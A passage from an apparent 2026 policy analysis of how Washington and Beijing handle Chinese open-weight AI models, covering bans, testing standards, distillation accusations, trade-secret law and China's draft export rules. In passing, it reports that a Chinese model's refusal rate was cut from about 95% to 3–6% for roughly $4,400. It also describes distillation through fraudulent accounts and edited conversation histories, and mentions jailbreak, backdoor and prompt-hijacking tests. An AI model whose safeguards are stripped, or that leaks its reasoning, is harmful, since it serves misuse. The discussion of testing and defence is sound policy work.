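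In July K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and officials began to discuss the models as well as the distillation. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on Axios reporting, reports that officials were looking for ways to discourage companies from using Chinese models without an outright ban, such as limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. According to Just Security, officials also floated an emergency declaration, warning letters from financial regulators and appearances before hostile congressional committees. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

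The government has not acted on most of these ideas so far. The September advisory on distillation gave American developers guidance on protecting themselves, and the November rule on remote access restricted chips. In October, Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-model company over distillation.

The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story from November 18, reports that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Officials hoped this would discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

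### The options and their legal basis

The table lists the main options, roughly from strictest to mildest:

| Option | Legal basis | Whom it reaches | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban | Emergency powers, or Commerce Department rules on foreign technology | American users and hosts | Existing copies, criminals, users abroad |
| Sanctions on named developers | Entity List, emergency powers, a 2022 law on trade-secret theft | The developer and firms that deal with it | Published weights, other developers |
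| Market access tied to tests | Probably a new law | Anyone who offers the model to American customers | Private use, users abroad |
| Ban in government and critical infrastructure | Purchasing rules; probably a new law for private operators | Agencies, contractors, operators of systems such as power grids | Ordinary businesses |
| Disclosure by users | Consumer protection law or a new rule | Companies that build Chinese models into their services | Companies that don't mind disclosing |
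| Support for American open models | Existing research and purchasing programmes, new spending by Congress | American developers | Current use of Chinese models |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The act exempts "informational materials", an exception that the Harvard Law Review blog says reflects First Amendment values of free access to information. In 2020 a federal judge relied on this exception, among others, to block a ban on TikTok downloads. It is unsettled whether the exception covers model weights, as it is whether weights are speech.

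*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a plan published in Just Security by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a narrower tool, the Commerce Department's programme on information and communications technology. The department could use it to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. In June 2024 the department used the programme to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, because Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 the department applied it to a whole category of technology, connected vehicles from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

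The programme gets much of its authority from the same emergency powers act, so a court might apply the same exception. A ban on hosting would probably hold up better in court than a ban on downloading, because it targets a commercial service rather than access to a file. It would also affect most American users of a model as large as K3, since few of them can run it themselves, though a company with its own servers could keep using it.

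Officials can easily overestimate what sanctions on a developer do. The Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, restricts what Americans may export to a company. It does not cover downloading what the company has published, although ChinaTechNews describes it as a way to block American access to a laboratory's technology. Z.ai was already on the list when Hugging Face's team used GLM-5.2 in July, and the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Z.ai's models.

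A listing does more damage to a company's access to suppliers. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* predicts that it would make cloud providers, chip distributors and equipment makers wary of dealing with the company. Sanctions under the emergency powers act could forbid Americans to do business with the company at all. Large American hosts then could not sign the separate agreement that Moonshot's licence requires of them, so they would have to drop K3 or break the licence.

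The government is on its firmest legal ground when it restricts its own purchases. A bipartisan bill from June 2025 would bar federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). A ban on contractors' use is harder to enforce, because contractors buy software from companies that may not know which model is inside it. CNAS similarly notes that code written for a startup may later end up with a defence contractor.

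Enforcement therefore depends on disclosure. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues for a "nutrition label" that lists the original model behind each AI service and where the provider processes data. He admits that it will influence careless companies more than indifferent ones. CNAS objects that labels mean nothing to customers unless someone has published test results for the models. This objection is strongest for notices aimed at the public. A traveller learns little from seeing that Airbnb uses Qwen, but a bank's security team can look up the model and decide what to test.

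### The House report of November 20

Two days after the Reuters story, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on Homeland Security and on the Chinese Communist Party published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. They had opened their inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and added DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted agencies, AI developers and researchers. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees asked whether American businesses had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

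The table gives the five findings with some of the evidence, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026):

| Finding | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|
| American companies use Chinese open models widely, but much of that use is hard to track | An assistant at Airbnb that runs on Qwen handles about 80,000 exchanges a day; Airbnb and DoorDash have paid no Chinese developer |
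| Price, adaptability and strong performance drive adoption, and no American open model competes | The best American open model came tenth in an independent ranking |
| Much Chinese progress rests on distillation, and American firms help to supply training data | The September advisory; a Forbes estimate that American firms sell Chinese laboratories $500 million of data a year |
| China publishes weights to make other countries dependent, and its companies have begun to charge | State investment, subsidised computing, licences that make large users negotiate |
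| The risks grow as the models improve | Cutting the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400 |

The 12 recommendations fall into five groups: build an American alternative, find out which models companies run, share threat information and strengthen defences, penalise illicit distillation, and set lasting rules with allies. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main proposals. The chairmen want a standard for tracing a model's origin and an AI bill of materials. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would also cover federal systems and allow narrow waivers.

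The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The evidence from DoorDash only partly supports the comparison. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families at a cost of at least $5,000 each, and said that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take six months. But it could move most of its other uses almost immediately, and replacing a model doesn't require removing physical equipment.

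A company is more likely to depend on a model's developer if it needs every new version to stay competitive, because the developer can change the terms for the next one.

Anysphere's case is better evidence for the chairmen's proposals on tracing. The company built Composer 2, its flagship coding model, on a model from Moonshot, and this became public only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. Until then, customers who wanted to avoid Chinese models had no way to know that Composer 2 was built on one.

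The committees chose the three companies as illustrations, so the cases can't show how common such use is. In the Reuters story, Airbnb said that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it runs the few Chinese models it uses only through approved American providers.

### Restrict Chinese models, or test them all?

CNAS opposes an immediate general ban. Washington can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. The plan therefore starts with CAISI testing new Chinese models and publishing the results quickly, preferably with allied institutes. The author, a former State Department official, saw CAISI test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat in the Commerce Department for months. The joint British and American assessment of K3 took days.

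The next step would be standards for trustworthy models. These would measure how easily a model can be jailbroken, whether instructions hidden in a document can hijack it, whether it has backdoors, and how closely its answers follow a foreign adversary's ideology. NIST can publish such standards but can't make them compulsory. Its guidance on protecting sensitive government information was also voluntary at first, but defence contractors now have to follow it. CNAS expects cloud companies and large customers to adopt the model standards before the government requires them.

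Large providers currently promise very little testing of Chinese models. Microsoft is the only one that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, R1, and it now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". CNAS thinks $60 million a year would let CAISI test Chinese models regularly.

The Commerce Department would restrict particular models, developers or uses only after testing. Restrictions based on evidence would be easier to defend in court. However, CNAS predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to meeting the standards, so the plan might result in something near a general ban.

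The ideology test is the weakest part of the plan, because restricting a model for its political opinions invites a First Amendment challenge that could also get the security rules struck down. CNAS is right that a locally hosted model can still repeat the Chinese government's account of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and a school or a news service should know this. The plan also cites CrowdStrike's finding that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned topics sensitive in China. That finding fits better with a security standard, because a tester can measure the flaws without judging anyone's politics.

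*Regulate, Don't Ban*, an article in Just Security, proposes the same rules for models from every country. Any model would need to pass tests on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies could offer it in the United States, and officials could withdraw it if later tests revealed a fault. The article rejects the idea that Chinese open models are too risky but American ones are not, calling it a "smokescreen for protectionism".

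CAISI can test any model whose weights are public, so it wouldn't need Moonshot's cooperation. But officials could test a Chinese model before publication only if the developer gave them access, as Moonshot did with K3. Failing a model after publication would keep it from American customers but not from anyone else.

The two proposals mainly disagree about whether a developer's country matters once the model has passed its tests. It matters mainly because tests can't yet find every backdoor, so a power company has good reason to consider whether a hostile government could have influenced the developer. This concern is much weaker for an assistant that answers questions about vacation rentals and has no access to other systems. The United States could apply the same capability tests to every model and consider origin only where a hidden fault would be disastrous.

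Companies that build on open models are more immediately concerned about losing access to them. In July, 179 AI companies asked the administration to preserve access to "open models already available worldwide, with proportionate safeguards", according to Just Security. If a startup that can't afford to train its own model lost K3, it would have to buy from a closed provider or use a weaker open model. The companies' wording is compatible with tests and with bans in a few sensitive places, but hardly with a ban on hosting.

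### What American firms and officials say about distillation

Accusations of distillation have given officials a reason to act against Chinese developers besides the dangers of the models. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also produce, so a provider can't detect distillation just by looking for unusually active customers. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for each laboratory as 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. In June Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack on the company.

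OpenAI made a similar accusation to Congress. It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically and had used third-party routers to hide their identity, as a Just Security article recounts.

The government's most specific claims came after K3. Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a pattern that a developer hides in a model's answers to recognise them later. Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable 5 without detection. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge.

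Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models and says its abilities come from original work. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also doubts the claim about Fable 5, because the timing makes it likely that the model "had no impact as a distillation teacher". The June export order took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks, so the public could use it for less than four weeks before K3 appeared. Moonshot might have added some of Fable 5's answers in a late round of fine-tuning, but most of K3's abilities can't have come from them.

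The wider accusation against Moonshot doesn't depend on Fable 5. The three agencies say Moonshot began distilling by mid-2025, and they list many older models, including several versions of Claude. They also list gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to use. Some of their other dates are wrong or at least badly worded. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models came out after that period.

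Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it has an interest in showing that rivals copied its work. A watermark is also weaker proof than it sounds, because people post AI answers widely online and a developer can pick them up in ordinary training data. Fedasiuk wants CAISI or another independent body to learn to verify an attack before the government punishes anyone for it.

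### How much does distillation explain?

Fedasiuk, who supports sanctions, thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington believe. Distillation helps a developer get a model to start reasoning, but R1 became more efficient mainly because DeepSeek changed its own training method. On this view, stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

Anthropic's figures also suggest this. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported, yet its models were among China's best. The number of exchanges is only a rough measure of how much a model gained, since a thousand solutions to hard problems may teach it more than a million ordinary answers, and DeepSeek may have relied more on other providers. Sokhansanj recommends that CAISI study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities and whether existing open models could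 serve the same purpose.

Providers have meanwhile made it harder. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced defences in October, including one called "preserved thinking". API customers usually send the whole conversation with each request, and could alter earlier parts of it to draw out the model's reasoning. Anthropic now restricts such changes and has separated its models more strictly from each other. The agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions whose use far exceeds one person's needs.

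Competitors that share information about suspicious customers, as the agencies recommend, risk breaking antitrust law, so Sokhansanj suggests a legal exemption for this purpose.

### Is distillation theft?

Copyright and patents offer little help. American law doesn't recognise an AI as an author, so most of a model's answers aren't copyrighted, and a distiller doesn't need to copy a patented method. Fedasiuk and Sokhansanj disagree mainly about trade-secret law.

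Fedasiuk argues that the trade secret is the behaviour of the whole model, which a distiller can learn only by collecting millions of answers. Sokhansanj replies that any customer can get those answers, so the developer has not kept the behaviour secret. The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a company pursue a trade-secret claim against a rival that had collected huge numbers of its public insurance quotes. But those quotes came from a private database, which the rival was partly rebuilding. A distiller imitates a model without obtaining its weights, so a court would have to extend the precedent to cover distillation.

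Sokhansanj considers the law against computer hacking more promising. Breaking a provider's terms of service has generally not been enough to violate that law since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). But a company that returns under false names after a provider has cut it off is getting around a barrier. An appeals court has upheld the hacking convictions of people who entered other people's details on a public state website to reach protected records.

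These laws are all hard to enforce against a company in China. *Regulate, Don’t Ban* recommends going through the US International Trade Commission, which can keep goods that infringe intellectual property out of the country. This would probably not work for a downloaded model, because an appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power over imported articles does not extend to data sent electronically.

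The remaining option is national security law, but Just Security calls using it to protect a company's intellectual property a clear abuse. A draft of Representative Bill Huizenga's bill nevertheless called for the government to identify offenders in China and Russia and consider both the Entity List and emergency powers, according to Bloomberg News' *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Huizenga also tried to attach the text to a larger bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

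Fedasiuk's proposed sanctions are easier to justify than a penalty for all distillation. They would punish the use of fake accounts and systematic evasion, but not training on public data or distilling an open model. American companies also use distillation. Elon Musk testified that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. Sanctions could still push the work towards middlemen in other countries, whom Fedasiuk would also sanction.

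Proof of fraud would not show that a model is dangerous, and an honestly built model could still help someone attack a hospital. If officials restrict K3 on the grounds of distillation, they leave equally capable models unrestricted whenever they can't prove copying.

### Can American open models replace Chinese ones?

American businesses would need Chinese models less if they had good American ones to download. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google all publish some. Amazon's Ergo came out too late for the House report to cover it. It still trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, which narrows the choice for companies that want the strongest open model, but many jobs don't need the strongest. A business that uses a model to sort support tickets may prefer Ergo if it is cheap enough and avoids questions from customers about China.

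American companies could probably publish stronger models if doing so were profitable. A developer that releases weights pays for training, while any hosting company can sell access to the model. Chinese developers face the same problem, but the House committees say that state funds and subsidised computing help them bear their losses.

Fedasiuk suggests several ways for public money to change this. Congress could pass the CREATE AI Act, which would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power and data for researchers. Some of those resources could go to developers who agree to publish models under permissive licences. The National Science Foundation could fund shared training data and tests. The Pentagon could promise to buy services based on American open models, much as its orders supported the early semiconductor industry.

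The research resource would cost an estimated $2.6 billion over six years, before any extra money for open models. That is about half of what Congress set aside to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, but only about $430 million a year, spread over many projects. The money would do more to support universities and small specialised models than to produce a rival to K3.1 Pro. A large purchase commitment could tempt a company that already has a strong model to publish it, but would also strain the defence budget.

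The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights, which would give developers legal protection if they met set conditions. This would cost the government less than subsidies. The conditions would have to be demanding, because fear of lawsuits is one of the few things that now make developers careful before they release a model.

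The risk with subsidies is that Amazon or Meta might collect public money for a model it would have released anyway. The Pentagon could limit this risk by paying only for models that beat the best Chinese open model of similar size at ordinary office and coding work. CAISI could run the comparison, and eligibility could also depend on the results of its hacking and biology tests.

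## How are China and other countries handling the same choice?

China's government faces much the same choice as Washington. It gains customers and influence when foreigners build on Chinese models, but it doesn't want its enemies to get the most dangerous abilities, or foreign companies to use for free what China has spent heavily to develop. Until 2026 it largely let developers decide what to publish. In October it proposed treating the publication of the most powerful models as an export that needs a licence, but promised to grant it more or less automatically.

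### Why Chinese companies publish

Many foreign customers won't send data to a Chinese company but will run a Chinese model on machines they control. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in an interview that the company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes the interview and reports that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 convinced Z.ai's managers that an open model could make a company famous and bring in paying customers later.

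Scarce chips are another reason. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a company with few chips struggles to serve customers and train its next model at the same time. If the model is open, hosting companies abroad can serve much of the demand with their own chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. Outside estimates are less pessimistic. Epoch AI's figures imply about a seventh as much computing power, and the best Chinese models trail by months. Even by these estimates, the shortage is severe enough to make outside hosts valuable.

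Cheung and Wang also argue that China makes up for missing hardware by letting developers around the world improve its models. This probably matters less, because a firm that fine-tunes Qwen for legal work doesn't improve the next Qwen, although outsiders do find faults and write useful software. Chinese chipmakers benefit more directly, because Huawei can tune its products for any published model without the developer's help. Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

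The Chinese government encourages open release because it wants developing countries to use Chinese technology. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up in Shanghai to help poorer countries get access to AI. The same month, an official from the industry ministry announced that downloads of Chinese open models had passed 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Download counts are a poor measure of use, however. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards and rules too. There is little evidence of this so far. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen, but that doesn't mean Singapore has adopted Chinese rules.

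Chinese companies disagree about whether openness is profitable. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only through an API. Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish the weights in full and managers who cared more about API revenue. Moonshot took a middle course with Kimi K3, whose licence requires large commercial hosts to agree to separate terms. As the models improve, customers have more reason to pay for them, which weakens the commercial case for giving them away.

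### What Beijing has said

On July 17, the day after Moonshot unveiled K3, President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He then said they must "ensure security and controllability", and he ended with a call to guard against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models. Some observers concluded from the speech that China would keep publishing its models whatever the risk. Webster disagrees, citing the remarks on security, and concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

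Chinese scholars and officials also connect open weights with independence. If a ministry, a bank or the army has a model's weights, it can run the model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. Gu Lingyun, an academic in Beijing, described such models as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". But this argument only supports giving the weights to Chinese institutions, which the state could do without releasing them worldwide. Gu also worried that neither the developer nor the regulator can trace a model once people have modified it and passed it on.

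The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3, so Webster infers that officials found the risk acceptable. One possible reason, which a senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang, is that few people have enough computing power to threaten China with such a model, and the United States, which does, already has better ones. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change officials' minds, since China's internet controls would make a revolt hard to organise even with AI. Cyberattacks on Chinese targets seem more likely to change them. When Webster wrote in August, British and American testers had found Chinese models well behind in hacking. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was performing about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so Chinese officials have less reason to be relaxed.

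Reuters reported on July 7 that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), the ideas included making the theft or leak of Chinese AI technology an offence under the National Security Law and restricting funding for start-ups. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes a proposal to limit foreigners' downloads of weights while still letting them use the models as a service. It also describes a commercial motive, which was to prevent Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and successful start-ups. Companies reportedly replied that tighter controls would slow innovation and limit adoption abroad (TechRepublic, *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data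 and Chip Technology*).

Legal scholars have proposed a more systematic approach. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers only have to file a record for basic open models, that frontier models be subject to a security assessment and export controls, and that models bearing on national security in principle not be published. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to forbid publication of any model that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the rule on computer flaws would bar publication of most good coding models.

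### The draft of October 16, 2026

China already has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. It lists prohibited and restricted technologies separately, and other laws set out how officials review applications, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Of the 40, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine.

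Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) translates the main AI thresholds from the official annex, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes some of the other items:

| Technology | Proposed status |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category | Prohibited |
| Agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
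| AI that generates and alters malicious code | Prohibited |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Large models with at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten | Restricted |
| Advanced agent systems: tasks of at least 20 steps, at least 60 agents at once, at least 200 tools | Restricted |
| Designs for AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced chip packaging | Restricted |
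| Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | Restricted |

A large model needs to meet only one of the three conditions. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would qualify by size if the ministry counts all of them and not just the 104 billion that are active for each token. It may still be below 10^26 operations, the only criterion in the American FRONTIER Act. The ranking condition would also catch a small, efficient model that reached the top ten, and the score needed to get there rises as the best models improve. The annex refers to mainstream public evaluations at the time of export, so a developer whose model ranks third on one test and fifteenth on another might not know whether it needs a licence. Deliberately scoring low to avoid the rule would cost a developer sales, because customers look at the same rankings.

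The ministry says the cyber controls should keep tools for attacking critical systems away from criminals and other hostile groups. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, gave Global Times a more commercial reason, saying the catalogue helps stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's newest technologies. The items on chips and clusters fit that reason better, since they have little to do with criminals.

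Chinese companies may still offer restricted models abroad through an API, an app or a website. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the Ministry of Commerce's explanation that the rules depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign API customer receives answers, but the model doesn't move. Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad moves the technology, so the exporter needs a licence. If the company instead installs the model on its own cloud abroad, it can get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers that less risky.

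Leaving out APIs also protects the industry's income. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this omission could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep growing abroad while Beijing gains more oversight of technology transfers. But the omission also makes the controls a weak defence against crime. If the thief who broke into South Korean banks used DeepSeek's API, the draft would not have prevented the break-ins.

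### Does publishing weights count as an export?

The ministry's explanation implies that openly releasing a model on the restricted list counts as an export, because it lists open-source release of AI technology among the exports that qualify for automatic licensing and similar relief. The ministry says companies will generally be able to export as soon as they report. Technology that is already public through open release or academic papers is outside the controls, so the rule would apply to the first upload and not to later copies.

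An automatic licence is a light burden, but it gives officials a record of every major release and a point at which they could intervene. The draft's thresholds are based on size, computing power and rank, and the published descriptions mention no test for dangerous abilities. Beijing could add a security assessment later, as Chen proposed, without arguing again about whether publication is an export.

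The treatment of prohibited technology is less clear. Nobody may export it, so a company presumably can't publish a model trained on core data. It is harder to tell whether a company could publish a general model that can write malicious code. GLM-5.3 is good at building exploits, but Z.ai sells it for many kinds of work. If officials decided that its weights contained prohibited malware technology, Z.ai could not publish a successor with the same skill. If they applied the ban only to specialised tools, it would not cover most open models. Token Runner could not confirm which companies' models the list would cover.

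GLM-5.3's weights were being made public as China's draft AI cyber export controls appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives other developers a reason to publish before the final catalogue takes effect.

In the meantime, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since October 16, but they do not need official approval. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), this covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and exports that were already under way. On October 23, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. This suggests that the requirement covers open weights, although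 a cautious company may register more than the law requires.

The duty to register did not end open releases, since Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. Public comments on the draft closed on November 15. The final text and the way officials handle the first applications could still change how publication is treated.

### Opposite gaps in two systems

| Activity | United States, December 2026 | China's draft |
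|---|---|---|
| Foreigners use a hosted model | No settled rule; the June letters restricted two models | Outside the controls |
| A company publishes new weights | No licence requirement | An export; automatic licensing for restricted models |
| People copy weights that are already public | Outside the controls | Outside the controls |
| A company installs unpublished weights abroad | No specific entry on the control list | Licence for restricted models, automatic on the company's own cloud |

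In June, the US government stopped foreigners from using two models whose weights were not available to them, but American companies could still publish the weights of equally powerful models worldwide. China's draft would instead restrict the publication of weights, which the old US AI Diffusion Rule exempted, and let foreigners keep using the models.

The Chinese approach better fits the usual meaning of a technology export and resembles the reasoning in the Commerce Department's older opinions on remote use. It's also easier for Beijing to enforce, because a Chinese developer is unlikely to win in court against its government, while an American developer could challenge a licence requirement for publishing on free speech grounds. Webster notes that Chinese officials can also stop a release without using formal law. That power makes the draft's generous terms less reassuring, because the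 government can withdraw its promise of automatic licences whenever it wants.

Neither the American nor the Chinese system does much about the risk that someone uses an open model to commit a crime. The United States does not control publication, and China would approve most publications automatically.

### What a country without a frontier model stands to lose

Countries that rely on American and Chinese AI now know that both governments may restrict it, but the losses would differ. In June, users of Fable 5 lost a working model within hours. If Beijing stopped publication, users who had already downloaded Kimi K3 would keep it and lose only later versions.

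TIMEWELL, a consultancy, described several ways China might tighten its controls. In the mildest, China first limits foreign users' access to APIs. In a harsher one, it blocks the export of new weights, while older copies remain in use abroad. Beijing has so far started with the weights instead, placing legal controls on them and leaving APIs alone. TIMEWELL also warns that a developer's permissive licence doesn't override its country's export law. In *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written before the draft, Gradient Flow didn't expect Chinese open models to disappear but advised against counting on every future release.

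Xie and Huang report that the ministry has promised extra help with technology exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. This could divide these countries, because a member might get a restricted model installed on its own machines faster than a non-member. It would be a Chinese form of selective sharing, and it gives governments a reason to join. Members get no advantage with published weights, which everyone can download, so Beijing would have to publish less if it wanted to use access as a reward.

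### What the hedges cost

The cheapest precaution is to keep a copy of the best open weights, their licence and the software needed to run them. At 1.56 terabytes, Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary two-terabyte disk. Neither the American rules nor the Chinese draft covers weights that are already public, so keeping a copy should be lawful if the user follows the licence. A government that plans to offer K3 to its whole economy through a commercial host should check the licence's clause on separate terms before it needs the model.

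A stored copy goes out of date, though. If the best open models stay six months behind the frontier, a copy a country has kept for a year is 18 months behind. This lag may not matter for translating documents or sorting applications, but it matters a great deal for defending computer systems, because attackers will be using newer models.

Running the copy costs far more than storing it. Webster estimates that the hardware to run the most capable models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. A national service would need many such systems, as well as electricity and engineers. A government can reduce the cost by running smaller models for routine work and reserving the large one for emergencies. It can also share a data centre with its neighbours, but it would then depend on a nearby government instead of a distant one.

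Singapore can keep its stored copy of Qwen's weights whatever Beijing does, but it still depends on other countries for the chips to run the model. Under the American chip rule of November, it may need Washington's permission to buy the best hardware. Chinese chips are an alternative, but they perform worse and would make Singapore dependent on China for both the model and the hardware.

A country can also adopt a model from a country whose government is less likely to restrict it. Because the Swiss developers of Apertus disclosed its code and training data, another country could continue the project without them, which is impossible with K3. But Apertus is less capable than the leading open models, and anyone who continued the project would need computing power and skilled researchers. European governments could pool their money to build a stronger model. This would give them more control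 than buying a subscription, but they would have to keep paying for new training runs to keep the model useful.

Most countries would probably get the best value from being able to switch between models. An agency can test a Chinese, an American and a European model on the same work, keep copies of the open ones and avoid software that works with only one of them. DoorDash says that models embedded in larger systems take the longest to replace. A ministry that kept such systems to a minimum could cope with the sudden withdrawal of a model at fairly low cost, though it would still have to pay to test every model it might need and to train staff to use more than one.

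### Could Washington and Beijing agree on testing?

The United States and China have agreed that humans should control decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. AsiaOne describes these as efforts to address existential risks. Neither the dialogue nor the channel is an agreement to test models before publication. But Xie and Huang report that when China's commerce ministry explained its export controls, it also called for cooperation to prevent the spread of dangerous AI and the loss of control over it.

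Companies can already cooperate with foreign testers. AISI and CAISI tested K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights, and a Chinese developer could probably arrange another such test without an export licence because the draft's controls don't cover access through an API. Beijing would still have to tolerate it, and Chinese officials may be unwilling to let an American agency examine a model before its release if the results are likely to be used to argue for sanctions.

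The dispute over distillation makes this worse. When American officials threatened to punish Chinese companies for it, China's commerce ministry accused the officials of "politicizing and instrumentalising technology" and of inventing grounds for sanctions. The United States would also be asking for something it doesn't require at home, because its voluntary review exempted open-weight models as of August. It has also kept its cyber benchmark secret, so it could hardly agree to use it jointly.

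Cyber tests are hard to start with. Each government uses hacking tools against the other, and a shared test could reveal which weaknesses the country that wrote it knows about. An agreement on biology looks more achievable, because neither country would be safe from a pandemic that a terrorist started with an open model's help. Beijing takes that danger seriously enough that its draft prohibits exports of technology for genetically modifying pathogens and enhancing their traits.

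A modest agreement could require each country to test its own developers' most capable open models for help with biological weapons before publication, and to warn the other through the incident channel if a model proved dangerous after release. China could ask for the results through its licensing system, while the United States would first have to extend its review to open weights. Compliance would be easier to check than in most arms agreements, since each side could download the other's models and repeat the tests. But these checks would happen after publication, so they could reveal a violation but not undo the release. They also would not cover the models that each country keeps secret.
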